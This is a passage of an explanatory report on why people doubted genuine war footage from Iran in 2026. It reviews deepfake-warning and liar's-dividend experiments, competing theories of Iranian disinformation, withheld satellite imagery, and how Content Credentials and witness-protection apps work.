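Only the forum's members wrongly doubted real footage more often than they wrongly trusted fakes. They had joined to look for AI-generated footage, and they could read each other's comments before deciding.

Such results can't establish that people once trusted too much and now trust too little, because each study used different pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found a bias towards accepting material as authentic. But in any year, people shown a set of strange-looking real photographs will wrongly call many of them fake. Some results don't show which way people erred. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were right only 54% of the time about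 a deliberately difficult set of images. They could have reached that figure by believing too much, by doubting too much or by guessing.

All these tests also prompted people to consider whether footage was made with AI. Someone scrolling past a video of a burning building may never ask whether it is real unless a comment suggests that it isn't.

### What warnings about deepfakes do

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested whether a general warning makes people reject real videos. A short notice above a video said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The notice didn't say that the video below it was fake.

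In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor posing as a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some participants saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake version of it, and about half of each group also saw the warning. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that a computer had faked the video. The warning made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at telling them apart. It raised the average rating by 0.73 points for the real recording and by about 0.5 points for the deepfake.

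The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney, and a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. This is an unusual position for a Republican, so people might reasonably wonder whether the clip was fake. Among 1,925 participants who knew Romney's party, the warning raised the suspicion rating by 0.26 points, and the share who thought the clip was a deepfake rose from 24% to 35%. The warning also made people less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, with the share falling by 14 percentage points.

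The warning had a modest to medium effect on real videos, about 0.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second. Standard deviations measure how widely people's answers spread, and researchers often use them to compare experiments with different scales.

In a 2020 experiment, when political deepfakes were rare and mostly crude, almost a quarter of the people who saw no warning thought the Romney clip was a deepfake. A similar figure from March 2026 would therefore not by itself show that people had come to trust real footage less.

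Ternovski and colleagues placed the warning directly above the video and asked their questions soon afterwards, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. They tested only one alarming message and caution that other kinds of information about deepfakes may not have the same effect. During the war, people could see such messages day after day, which might have deepened their suspicion or led them to stop noticing the messages.

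Some lessons about AI do seem to work without this side effect. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson:

- written tips on common faults in AI images
- the same tips with example pictures
- a game about finding the faults
- practice at judging images, with feedback
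- an explanation of how AI makes images

The participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved their recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points, and their trust in real images did not fall.

Earlier lessons in spotting fakes had mixed results. Geissler and colleagues cite tips that helped people spot fake images but made them worse at recognising real ones. So Chesney and Citron were right that public education can increase disbelief, but it doesn't have to. Lessons about visible faults may also go out of date, as the advice to count fingers did.

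Much of what viewers saw in March 2026 consisted of fact-checks saying that a particular picture was fake, rather than general warnings or lessons. These experiments don't test whether reading many such fact-checks makes people doubt the next real picture, which is the question that matters most for the photographs from Minab.

### Does calling a true story fake work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the main experiments on whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. The five experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 and included 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, all of whom had since left politics.

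In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a statement the researchers had written, in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician appealed to the idea that nobody can be sure what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to stand firm. A comparison group saw no response.

When people read about a scandal, the false claim raised their support for the politician. Averaged across the experiments, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations for the version about uncertainty and 0.21 for the version about opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

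It mostly failed for scandals that people watched on video. The researchers tested both versions in two experiments, and only one of the four tests showed a gain. In November 2022, the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

They suggest possible reasons why this test's result differed from that of the same test in 2021. The country had just held elections, so partisan feeling was high. More people also knew about deepfakes: 22% had never heard of them in the first experiment, compared with only 8% in November 2022. If growing awareness was the cause, the trend since then is worrying, but one positive result isn't enough to establish the cause.

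The researchers also think the wording of the denials may explain part of the gap between written and video scandals. To believe that a video is a deepfake, people must suppose that someone made the effort to fake it, whereas a written story might be false because a reporter was careless.

The results on belief are less consistent than those on support. The last experiment, which used only written stories, asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 35 or 36% of those who saw a false claim. But the other experiments that compared a false claim with silence used vaguer questions and found no significant change in belief. Some people may therefore have supported the politician more without believing the denial, perhaps because they liked someone who fought back.

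One experiment compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial as responses to a scandal. The claim of misinformation did better than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This is a problem for the theory of the liar's dividend, which holds that public knowledge of fakes gives liars an extra advantage. The benefit in these experiments may be little more than what politicians have always gained by denying a scandal. Schiff and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that plain denials may also work better now than they once did.

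A single false claim by a politician didn't reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, probably because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Trust was already low. Only 23 to 33% of people who saw no response said they trusted the media, depending on the experiment. So these experiments offer no evidence that one lie about one story reduces trust in the media generally, though they can't rule out that hundreds of such lies would.

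The second experiment also tested a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. Among people who saw it, the gain in support disappeared. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the original gain was only 0.08 standard deviations.

### What happened in Ukraine and Sudan

Two studies of earlier wars looked at what people wrote online. For *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) collected tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". After removing duplicates, bare news links and other unusable material, they analysed 1,231 tweets in English, German and French.

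The researchers found 60 tweets that called real media fake and only 11 that correctly identified a deepfake. Another 85 expressed a loss of trust in footage from the war. Many false accusations concerned a genuine video of Vladimir Putin in which a visual glitch made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as proof that he was in hiding or seriously ill. Four years later, people treated Netanyahu's apparently vanishing ring as similar proof.

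The gap between 60 and 11 is less alarming than it looks, because that war had few deepfakes to identify and a huge amount of real footage to misjudge. The researchers also searched only for tweets that mentioned deepfakes, so the 85 distrustful tweets are 7% of that sample and don't measure how common distrust was among people following the war. The study can't show that trust fell because it has no earlier period to compare with.

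It does show that false AI accusations spread in wartime before AI video was any good. The best-known deepfake of the Ukraine war, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to surrender, was so poor that many users mocked it. People had heard enough about deepfakes to suspect real videos, even though the fakes gave them little reason to.

The liar's dividend failed in one case from Sudan's civil war. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures. He said it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". The recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked comments under his post. Two (1.9%) accepted the denial, while 91% expressed distrust.

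Many commenters argued that AI couldn't have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others brought up Ardol's reputation or told him to stand by his words. A speaker the audience already distrusts has little to gain from dismissing a real recording as a deepfake, however much people worry about AI.

The study also looked at responses to an AI-generated recording, posted by an Israeli news presenter in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82% were distrustful, but only about a tenth of the reasons people gave had to do with AI. Commenters more often attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording as real and defended the apparent orders. Mohamed concludes that commenters judged both recordings largely by their political loyalties.

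Popular comments are a poor guide to what readers who didn't comment thought, and Mohamed left out comments containing obscenities, which probably removed some of the angriest. The authentic recording was audio from 2023, when commenters could still point to things that AI voices did badly, and the same arguments would be much less convincing in 2026.

### How far the American results apply to footage from Iran

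Schiff and colleagues measured support for politicians who were defending themselves against scandals. Most of the people who called pictures from Minab and Tehran fake were strangers with no scandal of their own to escape, so that measure doesn't apply to them. The closest match is Trump's claim that Iran's explosive boats didn't exist, but the experiments used retired politicians and old remarks, while almost everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. The researchers think a serving leader might gain more from a false claim, but that attitudes to such a leader might also be harder to change.

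Their finding that video resists denial is the least safe to apply to this war. Participants watched clips of about ten seconds in which a politician made a remark. War footage often shows smoke, rubble and strangers, so viewers have no familiar face or voice to check against memory. AI video has also improved greatly since 2022, so by March 2026 viewers no longer had good reason to think video was hard to fake.

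On the other hand, viewers of the war could often find more evidence than the survey participants, who saw one clip or transcript and one denial. A big strike might produce several videos from different angles, satellite pictures and reports from journalists on the spot. This extra evidence protected footage from Tel Aviv or the Gulf better than footage from provincial Iran, where the blackout delayed everything. The fact-check that cancelled the politician's gain also appeared within the same survey, whereas corrections about Iranian pictures often came days after the accusation, if the same viewers saw them at all.

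The results on warnings probably apply more widely, because they don't depend on loyalty to a particular politician. A general warning made people doubt footage of both an unknown actor and a well-known senator, and the effect doesn't seem specific to American politics. Its size in wartime is unknown. The Sudanese comments suggest that people who care strongly about one side may ignore a warning when a picture suits them and use it to dismiss pictures that don't.

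None of this research covers people inside Iran. The blackout kept most of them off the platforms where researchers could have counted their comments, and a survey taken then would have reached mainly the few with a working connection. People who lived near a place shown in footage, such as Niloofar Square, could also go and look for themselves, which no participant in these experiments could do.

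## Was the doubt an Iranian strategy, or did it come from all sides?

Nobody knows how much the war reduced trust, but commentators soon offered explanations for why people doubted real footage. Some blamed the number of convincing fakes, some an Iranian plan, and others every party to the conflict. The answer affects what anyone can do about the doubt, because governments can try to disrupt a plan but not a habit that millions of people share.

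### Three accounts of the doubt

Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, published the simplest account of the doubt in the first days of the war. It interviewed Jeremy Carrasco, an expert on AI content, who thinks the worst effect of fake videos is on how people see real ones. Once fakes are common and convincing, people start to doubt everything, including real footage, without anyone having to plan it. The magazine thought some creators were celebrating the American and Israeli strikes, while others seemed to want to undermine public confidence or confuse people about what was real. Carrasco gave the interview in February, apparently before the bombing began, so he was predicting how people would react rather than describing how they reacted to this war.

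*When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion essay published in late March 2026 by the national security website The Cipher Brief, blames Iran for the doubt. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity company that republished the essay, identifies the author as Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA. Ewbank argues that Iran's main aim was "epistemic disruption", or damaging people's ability to form reliable beliefs, rather than persuading them of anything in particular. On this theory, Iran circulates enough obviously synthetic material to make audiences sceptical of all images. Audiences then find it easier to dismiss authentic pictures of Iranian strikes abroad or of the protesters killed in January.

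Alimardani and Rigot, writing in July, blame all the warring parties for the doubt. They use the phrase "ambient uncertainty" for a general doubt that lets anyone dismiss documented evidence as fake. In their view, Iran's government spent decades creating the conditions for disbelief, which its enemies now exploit too. They say a lie can succeed even if fact-checkers disprove it, as long as it makes people doubt the truth for a while. They also warn that whoever spreads doubt can lose control of it.

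### Do Ewbank's examples point to Iran?

Ewbank's main examples of making real pictures look false are the heatmaps of the Niloofar Square photographs and the error level analysis of the New York Times crowd picture. The essay presents both as innovations in Iran's campaign. But Iran's government wanted people to believe these pictures, which showed wounded civilians and a cheering crowd. Tech Policy Press doesn't attribute the heatmaps or the error level analysis to Iran, and the latter spread most widely among Iranians abroad.

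A state trying to destroy all trust may be willing to sacrifice its own pictures, but this makes the theory very hard to test, because any false accusation would count as evidence of the plan, whichever side it hurt. Iranian officials also seemed to want people to believe their pictures. The foreign minister, for example, posted a picture of the Minab graves. In February, before the war, the Guards-affiliated news agency Fars complained that "hostile movements" had called its film of a pro-government rally AI-generated, according to The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026).

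Spreading doubt about all footage would have weakened Iran's own case against the United States and Israel. Most of the bombs were falling on Iran, so many of the real pictures supported that case.

The theory is more plausible for the January killings, because the government had good reason to want people to doubt the evidence. Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes the government's defenders, Iranian and foreign, calling authentic videos fake, old or AI-generated. The cleric Ahmad Alamolhoda had said something similar about protest footage in early January. But official messages abroad mostly disputed who caused the violence, rather than whether it happened. *Axis of amplification* (2026), by the extremism research organisation ISD, examined nearly 800 English-language posts by Iranian state-linked accounts between 28 December and 17 January. The posts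 used the word "riots" about six times as often as "protests" and blamed American and Israeli agents.

### What Cyabra and the FDD measured

Ewbank relies on Cyabra's figures for the size of Iran's campaign. Cyabra counted posts that promoted Iran's side of the war and the number of times they were viewed, and it classified 19% of the accounts involved as fake. Ewbank mentions only "a notable percentage" of inauthentic accounts and concludes that the content was "engineered".

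Cyabra did find signs of coordination, including identical videos with nearly identical captions and a burst of 1,053 posts in one hour on 5 March. It counted 37,000 posts over eight days, or about 190 an hour, so the burst was between five and six times the average rate. That is suspicious, but big news can cause a similar burst. The evidence that the campaign came from Iran is weaker. It consists largely of a theme (Iran is winning) and a hashtag that Cyabra had also seen in Iran-linked campaigns in 2024, and sincere supporters of Iran could easily have used both.

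Cyabra didn't measure doubt. The three stories it found most often were that Iran was hitting its targets, that it had formidable weapons, and that it had tricked its enemies into bombing decoys. A second investigation, described in Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, followed 47 fake accounts whose videos drew over 40 million views by 23 March. The videos showed invented military funerals, American soldiers in distress and children grieving for parents in the US forces. All of this material encourages viewers to believe something specific and false, which Ewbank says was not the main aim.

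The decoy story comes closest to an attack on real footage. On 1 March the US military released a recording of strikes on Iranian warplanes. Within hours, accounts posted videos of Iranians painting the outlines of aircraft on a runway, suggesting that the Americans had hit painted decoys. These posts cast doubt on what the recording showed, but they depended on viewers accepting that the recording was genuine.

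*Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, states that networks linked to Iran's government made most of the videos in circulation, but gives no figures. It cites the 110 or so fakes that The New York Times found and has no count of its own. That same week, Max Lesser, an analyst at the institute, told PolitiFact that accounts in India and Pakistan had spread false claims about the war, some apparently for money.

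Ewbank cites the FDD brief for the claim that Russia and China amplify Iranian material. The brief gives three recent examples from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts and none from Russia. It also differs from Ewbank on the purpose of the fakes, which it describes as spreading a false story of Iranian success and Western failure.

### What is known about Iran's intentions

Researchers have tied some covert accounts to Iran much more firmly. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) describes a network affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards whose members claimed to live in places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland. Euronews (2026) reports that some of them posted photographs of Scottish scenery and supported Scottish independence for months to gain followers. After the strikes of 28 February, the accounts switched to supporting Iran. This looks planned, but the operators presumably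 wanted their followers to believe them, since they had spent months winning their trust.

Much of Iran's campaign was overt. In *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, calls Iran's approach "not fundamentally deceptive". Embassies posted sarcastic replies to Trump, and a channel called Explosive Media made popular AI videos with Lego-style figures. One of its representatives has described the Iranian government as "a customer". Official Iranian accounts on X drew roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days of the war. The Lego videos are "obviously synthetic", but a viewer can watch them without becoming more suspicious of a real photograph from Minab.

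Swanbeck (2021), in *How to Understand Iranian Information Operations*, distinguishes persuasion from disruption by whether operators take one side of a quarrel or both. Russian operators often invent people on both sides, which suggests that they want to deepen the division. Iranian operators usually argue for one side. Iran could have changed its methods since the article appeared five years ago. But Ben Yaakov and Pack (2026), who do see a deliberate Iranian strategy in this war, describe its aims in *From Missiles to Minds* as wearing down civilians and influencing political decisions. Iran could pursue both aims without making people give up on evidence.

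The best support for Ewbank comes from the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes a two-part strategy of making fake footage and calling real footage AI-generated. For the first part, it cites an AI video that portrayed a small laundry-room fire on the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford as a catastrophe. For the second, it cites social media accounts that called Netanyahu's press conference a deepfake, but it doesn't identify who ran them.

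Outlets tied to the Iranian state did encourage the Netanyahu rumour. Tasnim's article called the café video fake, and a state news agency reported on 15 March that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive. Tuquero (2026) notes that the rumour was already surging by then, so the Guards were taking advantage of a rumour they hadn't started. Even in this case, the doubt supported the specific false belief that Netanyahu was dead.

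Iran-linked outlets sometimes falsely called real footage AI-generated when it suited them, but no published order, contract or internal report shows that Iran intended to destroy trust in images generally. Some of the doubt helped Iran, but that does not prove Iran organised it. Doubt about the Minab graves helped the United States, and the same reasoning would imply that Washington organised that doubt.

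Better evidence of intent may exist. Brandt points out that AI companies sometimes see influence operators use their models to write promotional material, and even performance reviews that list a campaign's achievements. A review that praised staff for making people distrust real footage would be much stronger evidence than another count of views.

Iran's opponents have run covert campaigns too. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, exposed more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI to urge Iranians to revolt. The profiles' activity was at least partly synchronised with Israel's military campaign in June 2025. In March 2026, ASL19 found fakes about the new war that portrayed Iran's rulers as weak and humiliated. Such fakes could add to general doubt as much as Iran's did, whatever their makers intended.

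### Explanations that need no plan

Even without AI, people reject unwelcome evidence. During the January protests, the far-right American commentator Nick Fuentes called reports of up to 20,000 deaths Israeli propaganda, according to ISD. Accounts on the far left dismissed critical news organisations and human rights groups as mouthpieces for Washington or Tel Aviv. Neither accusation depended on how the pictures looked. Alimardani and Rigot themselves describe a human rights defender from Tigray, whom they call Almaz, whose opponents edited pictures and fabricated evidence against her. The Tigray war, fought from 2020 to 2022, was nearly over before AI image generators became widely available.

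Most of the documented accusers doubted only pictures that hurt their side, and they weren't uncertain. The opposition accounts that wrongly rejected the Minab graves, for example, were confident. This fits poorly with the idea of ambient uncertainty, because people who were unsure about everything should also have doubted pictures that suited them. Alimardani and Rigot's other claim, that every side dismisses evidence when doing so is convenient, fits the cases much better.

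AI may still have made such dismissals easier. Someone who calls a photograph AI-generated only has to imagine one person at a computer, rather than a staged scene with actors, make-up and a crew who all keep quiet. Alimardani told PolitiFact that "looks AI-generated" has become a way to discredit real documentation with very little effort.

Much of the distrust among Iranians had a cause older than the war. ASL19 attributes the belief that wounded civilians were actors partly to the government's record of false stories about the deaths of its own citizens, such as Kian Pirfalak and Nika Shakarami, a boy and a teenage girl killed during the 2022 protests. Those stories are a good reason to doubt an official caption, but not to assume that the wounds are make-up. This history explains little about why people in other countries thought Netanyahu's hand had six fingers.

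Warnings about fakes may also spread doubt. Atlantic Council (2024) notes that the false claim about Kamala Harris's crowd in Detroit followed months of predictions that AI would flood elections with deception. The supposed proof was that Harris's plane didn't reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. The timing alone doesn't show that the predictions caused the accusation. The experiments by Ternovski and colleagues are better evidence, because in them a general warning made people more suspicious of a genuine video.

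Ewbank's essay includes a warning of this kind, calling the information environment "majority-synthetic" because automated programs now account for 51% of web traffic. That figure includes search engines indexing pages, and it doesn't measure how many pictures are fake. A reader who took the phrase literally would think any given war photograph was probably fake.

### Researchers who think the fears are exaggerated

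Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, are among the best-known sceptics. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and found that the outsized effects many people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In an article for the Reuters Institute, they call current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence" and advise people to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

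A study by the Israeli Internet Association suggests that AI's share of wartime falsehoods was also smaller than many people assumed. It covered 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations during the June 2025 war. The Jerusalem Post reports that over 70% of the false content was real material with a misleading time, place or framing, and that AI had produced about a fifth. This conflicts with Ewbank's statement that AI produced most of the misinformation in that war. But fact-checks aren't a random sample of what people saw, and the proportion of AI material had probably risen by March 2026.

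Critics can fairly answer that AI video has improved a lot since the 2024 elections, and that voters know far more about their own politicians than most people know about a street in Tehran. The "yet" in Simon and Altay's title allows for such changes. Their argument is also about elections, and mainly about whether AI changes how people vote. A fake that persuades nobody could still make viewers more suspicious of the next real video, so their findings don't rule out Carrasco's prediction. But the findings do count against assuming that AI content must have had a large effect just because there was so much of it.

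### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian plan to spread general doubt | Internal documents that state this aim, or accounts tied to Iran that attack real pictures on all sides | No published document or firmly attributed case |
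| Partisanship | People doubt pictures that hurt their side and accept similar ones that help it | Fits most documented accusations, but nobody has measured it for this war |
| Distrust of the Iranian state | People doubt a picture credited to Iranian media but believe it from another source | Plausible from Iranians' comments, but untested |
| Alarm about fakes | Doubt rises after warnings, even among people who have seen few fakes | Found in American experiments, not during this war |
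| Common, convincing fakes | Doubt rises with exposure to fakes, even about pictures in which the viewer has no stake | Untested for this war |

One experiment could test three of these explanations at once. Researchers would show people genuine photographs of bombed homes, randomly varying whether the caption named Tehran or Tel Aviv and whether the credit named an Iranian or a foreign agency. Some participants would first see a series of AI fakes. If supporters of each side mainly doubted the other side's damage, that would point to partisanship. If the credit made the biggest difference, distrust of the Iranian state would be the better explanation. If people who had seen the fakes doubted the photographs more, whatever the caption or credit, that would support Carrasco's explanation.

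## What would help genuine footage withstand accusations of fakery?

Doubt about real footage made more work for people who investigate attacks on civilians. Sam Dubberley, who heads the technology and investigations division at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that AI fakes have slowed his team's examination of possible war crimes but haven't changed its methods. Investigators can spot obvious fakes quickly, but they have more material to sort through and need longer to convince a public that questions everything. Mahsa Alimardani's team at WITNESS was getting more requests for forensic examinations than ever before, though neither she nor Dubberley put a number on the delay.

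Human Rights Watch and the investigative group Bellingcat also preserve digital evidence for possible trials. They must now show where and when a picture was taken and that it is not AI-generated or manipulated. A trial may come many years after a war, when AI can imitate almost anything, so it will be important for an archive to prove that it already held a file in March 2026. A defence lawyer could then blame only the image generators that existed at the time.

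### The missing satellite images

Satellite pictures were one of the few checks on footage from Iran that didn't depend on anyone inside the country. Much of that check disappeared in the second week of the war. Planet Labs, a Californian company whose 200 or so satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, restricted its images in stages:

- 6 March: Planet holds back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days.
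- 10 or 11 March: It lengthens the delay to 14 days and adds all of Iran.
- 4 April: It begins withholding images indefinitely, including those taken since about 8 March. It promises exceptions for urgent needs and for the public interest.
- 5 July: SatNews (2026), a trade publication, reports that Planet has quietly lifted the restrictions and reopened its archive.

Planet described the March delays as its own decision. According to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), the company had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop hostile forces from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. In April, Planet instead said it was complying with a US government request made to all satellite imagery providers (Shakil, 2026). Its main American competitor, Vantor, said it had received no explicit request and was applying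 its own long-standing policy. The companies' accounts conflict, at least on whether the government asked every provider.

The fullest account of the restrictions is Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). It explains that American satellite operators have needed a government licence since 1992, and that the licence lets the government order them to withhold images for national security, a power called "shutter control". The government has never formally used it, and under a 2020 rule change any restriction should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. A voluntary request to withhold images presumably doesn't have to meet that standard.

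Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted the need for some delay but told the Columbia Journalism Review that two weeks was enough to prevent targeting. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. There is some case for a longer hold, since an attacker can use even an old picture of a damaged base to decide whether to strike it again. But the magazine found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources.

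Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said in June that critics had mischaracterised the hold. Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026) quotes him as saying that core customers still had immediate access and that the company supplied media clients "on an as-needed basis" where this posed no security problem. His account supports the journalists' complaint more than it rebuts it, because reporters could no longer browse the archive for damage nobody had told them about and had to ask the company for images of places where they already suspected damage.

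Fighting resumed three days after the report that Planet had reopened its archive. On 6 October, the imagery dealer Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* still described zones in the Middle East where the dealer couldn't deliver high-resolution pictures. The zones had "shrunk significantly" in the weeks before, and Apollo offered to check each order individually. Apollo sells images from several companies and doesn't name the ones still holding pictures back.

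### What investigators did without them

The investigator Benjamin Strick told the Columbia Journalism Review that the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Missiles hit the school in Minab six days before Planet first delayed releasing images, and Strick says Planet's pictures were central to documenting the damage and the disturbed ground. If the strike had come in mid-April, anyone refuting the claim that the graves were fake would have needed pictures from another supplier or a special release.

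Other suppliers existed. Airbus in France sells single images for a few hundred dollars. Bellingcat mapped damage with radar data from Sentinel-1, one of the European Union's Copernicus satellites, whose data is free. But each pixel from Sentinel-2, the Copernicus satellite that takes colour pictures, covers 10 by 10 metres, so its images can show a flattened factory but not a row of graves.

The Washington Post was able to use satellite images from Iran, a source few of its readers would trust, by checking them against images from other providers. Iran's images showed more than a hundred alleged hits on bases and other sites used by the United States and its partners. The reporters laid these over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and compared them with newer, coarser ones from Copernicus, and found that the damage matched. In older Planet images they also found ten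 damaged structures that Iran's images didn't show. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said recent Planet images would have allowed more precision and full confidence that the Iranian ones were legitimate.

Satellite images are too expensive for a family in Minab to buy. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, worries that relying on them this much will lead people with power to believe accounts of harm only from investigators who can afford the images.

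### How Content Credentials work

Satellite images and geolocation can be used to check a picture after it is published. Another approach is to attach evidence when the picture is taken. The best-known system for this is Content Credentials, a technical standard from the industry group C2PA. It attaches a record of where the file came from and how it was changed, protected by a digital signature.

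1. The camera calculates a hash of the file. A hash is a short code worked out from all the data in the file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code.
2. The camera writes a record containing the hash and facts such as the time, the device and, if the owner allows it, the place.
3. It signs the record with a secret key stored in the device. A certificate from a recognised authority links the matching public key to the camera's maker.
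4. If someone crops or brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds the edit to the history, hashes the new version and signs again. The earlier record stays inside the new one.
5. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this record, and looks up the certificate.

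A toy example shows why this is hard to forge. Suppose the file consists of two brightness values, 142 and 122. The toy hash triples the first, adds the second and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 548, so the remainder is 20. To sign the file, the camera raises 20 to a secret power, 7, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The result, 26, is the signature, which the camera publishes with the picture.

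The viewer's software has only a public power, 3. It raises 26 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 20, which matches the hash it calculated from the picture. If a forger changes the 142 to 143, the hash becomes 23 and the check fails. The forger can't make a new signature without the secret power.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret power by trial and error, and many different pictures would share the hash 20. Real systems use numbers so large that neither kind of attack is practical.

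Credentials would have strengthened Erfan Kouchari's defence of the Niloofar Square photographs. A signed camera file and a signed editing history would have shown which version came first and how the software changed the lighting.

### What happens when a platform removes the data

When a social network compresses a picture on upload, the file changes and no longer matches the hash in the record. Many networks also delete the record, along with other hidden information. The viewer's software then can't distinguish the picture from one that never had credentials. The same is true of a screenshot, such as the one ERFI tested of The New York Times's crowd photograph.

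Missing credentials are therefore not evidence that footage is fake. Removing them also helps forgers, because an AI tool's label is lost as easily as a camera's signature.

A platform could instead check the credentials on upload, record that it had compressed the picture, and sign the smaller copy itself. Viewers would then have to trust the platform as well as the camera. Another remedy is to embed an invisible watermark in the picture, or store a digital fingerprint of it, so that software can look up the original record in a database. Such matching is less certain than a hash because it has to tolerate small changes, and heavy editing may destroy the watermark.

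Even without help from platforms, a newspaper can put the signed original on its own website. That doesn't reach people who saw only the accusation, but it gives fact-checkers something much better than a screenshot to examine.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the caption is accurate. A signed photograph of the Minab burial ground could record when and where someone took it, but the signature wouldn't verify a caption from Abbas Araghchi saying that the graves were for more than 160 girls. A signature also can't show whether people in a picture are acting.

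The value of a signature also depends on who signs. The Tehran Times could have put a valid signature on its altered satellite picture of a US base, but that would have proved only that the picture came from the Tehran Times. If Netanyahu's office had signed his café video, people who thought the office was hiding his death would have had little reason to change their minds, since the office would have controlled the signing key.

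Cameras can be fooled as well. If someone photographs an AI image on a good screen, the camera will sign the result because it is technically a real photograph. In 2025 a user found that one Nikon model could be tricked into signing a picture that had no credentials, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. That was the right response, but honest photographers lost valid credentials on their earlier pictures.

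Still, credentials make it harder to lie about real footage, because anyone who calls a signed file from a known camera fake has to explain how someone got around the signature.

### Witnesses who can't afford to be identified

A record of the exact time, place and device would help a court believe a photograph, but it can be dangerous for someone in Iran because it could also help the police find the photographer. Guards had searched phones for protest footage in January, and during the war people who shared pictures of bombed places risked prosecution. Leaving out the photographer's name may not protect them, because a street corner and a time can be enough to identify the window where the picture was taken.

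Alimardani and Rigot therefore argue that protecting witnesses has to come before proving pictures authentic. They recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let people record evidence, encrypt it and control the identifying data attached to it.

Proofmode mainly helps users show that a picture is genuine, while Tella mainly helps them hide it. When the user takes a picture, Proofmode calculates a hash, gathers details such as the time and information about the device, and signs them. The user can switch off riskier details, including the location, and decides whether to share the proof with the picture. Tella stores pictures in an encrypted part of the phone, outside the normal gallery, so a guard who scrolls through the gallery won't find them. It can also disguise itself as an ordinary app such as a calculator, but the disguise may not survive a thorough search. Encryption doesn't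 help if the police force the user to hand over the password.

A sensible compromise is to publish a copy without the identifying data and send the complete file, encrypted, to an investigator or archive abroad. The public then has to trust whoever holds the complete file, but a court might later be able to examine it. Alimardani and Rigot also recommend keeping copies in several archives, so that one attack on a server can't destroy the record.

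During the internet blackout, a phone can sign a picture offline but can't get a trusted timestamp from an outside service, and its own clock is easy to change. Sending a hash of a video would partly solve this. The kind most systems use is only 64 letters and digits long, so a witness with a minute of poor connection could send the hash alone and smuggle out the video weeks later. If the two matched, the video must have existed when the hash arrived. That would rule out someone having made it afterwards in response to events, but it wouldn't show that the video was real.

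### How common credentials are

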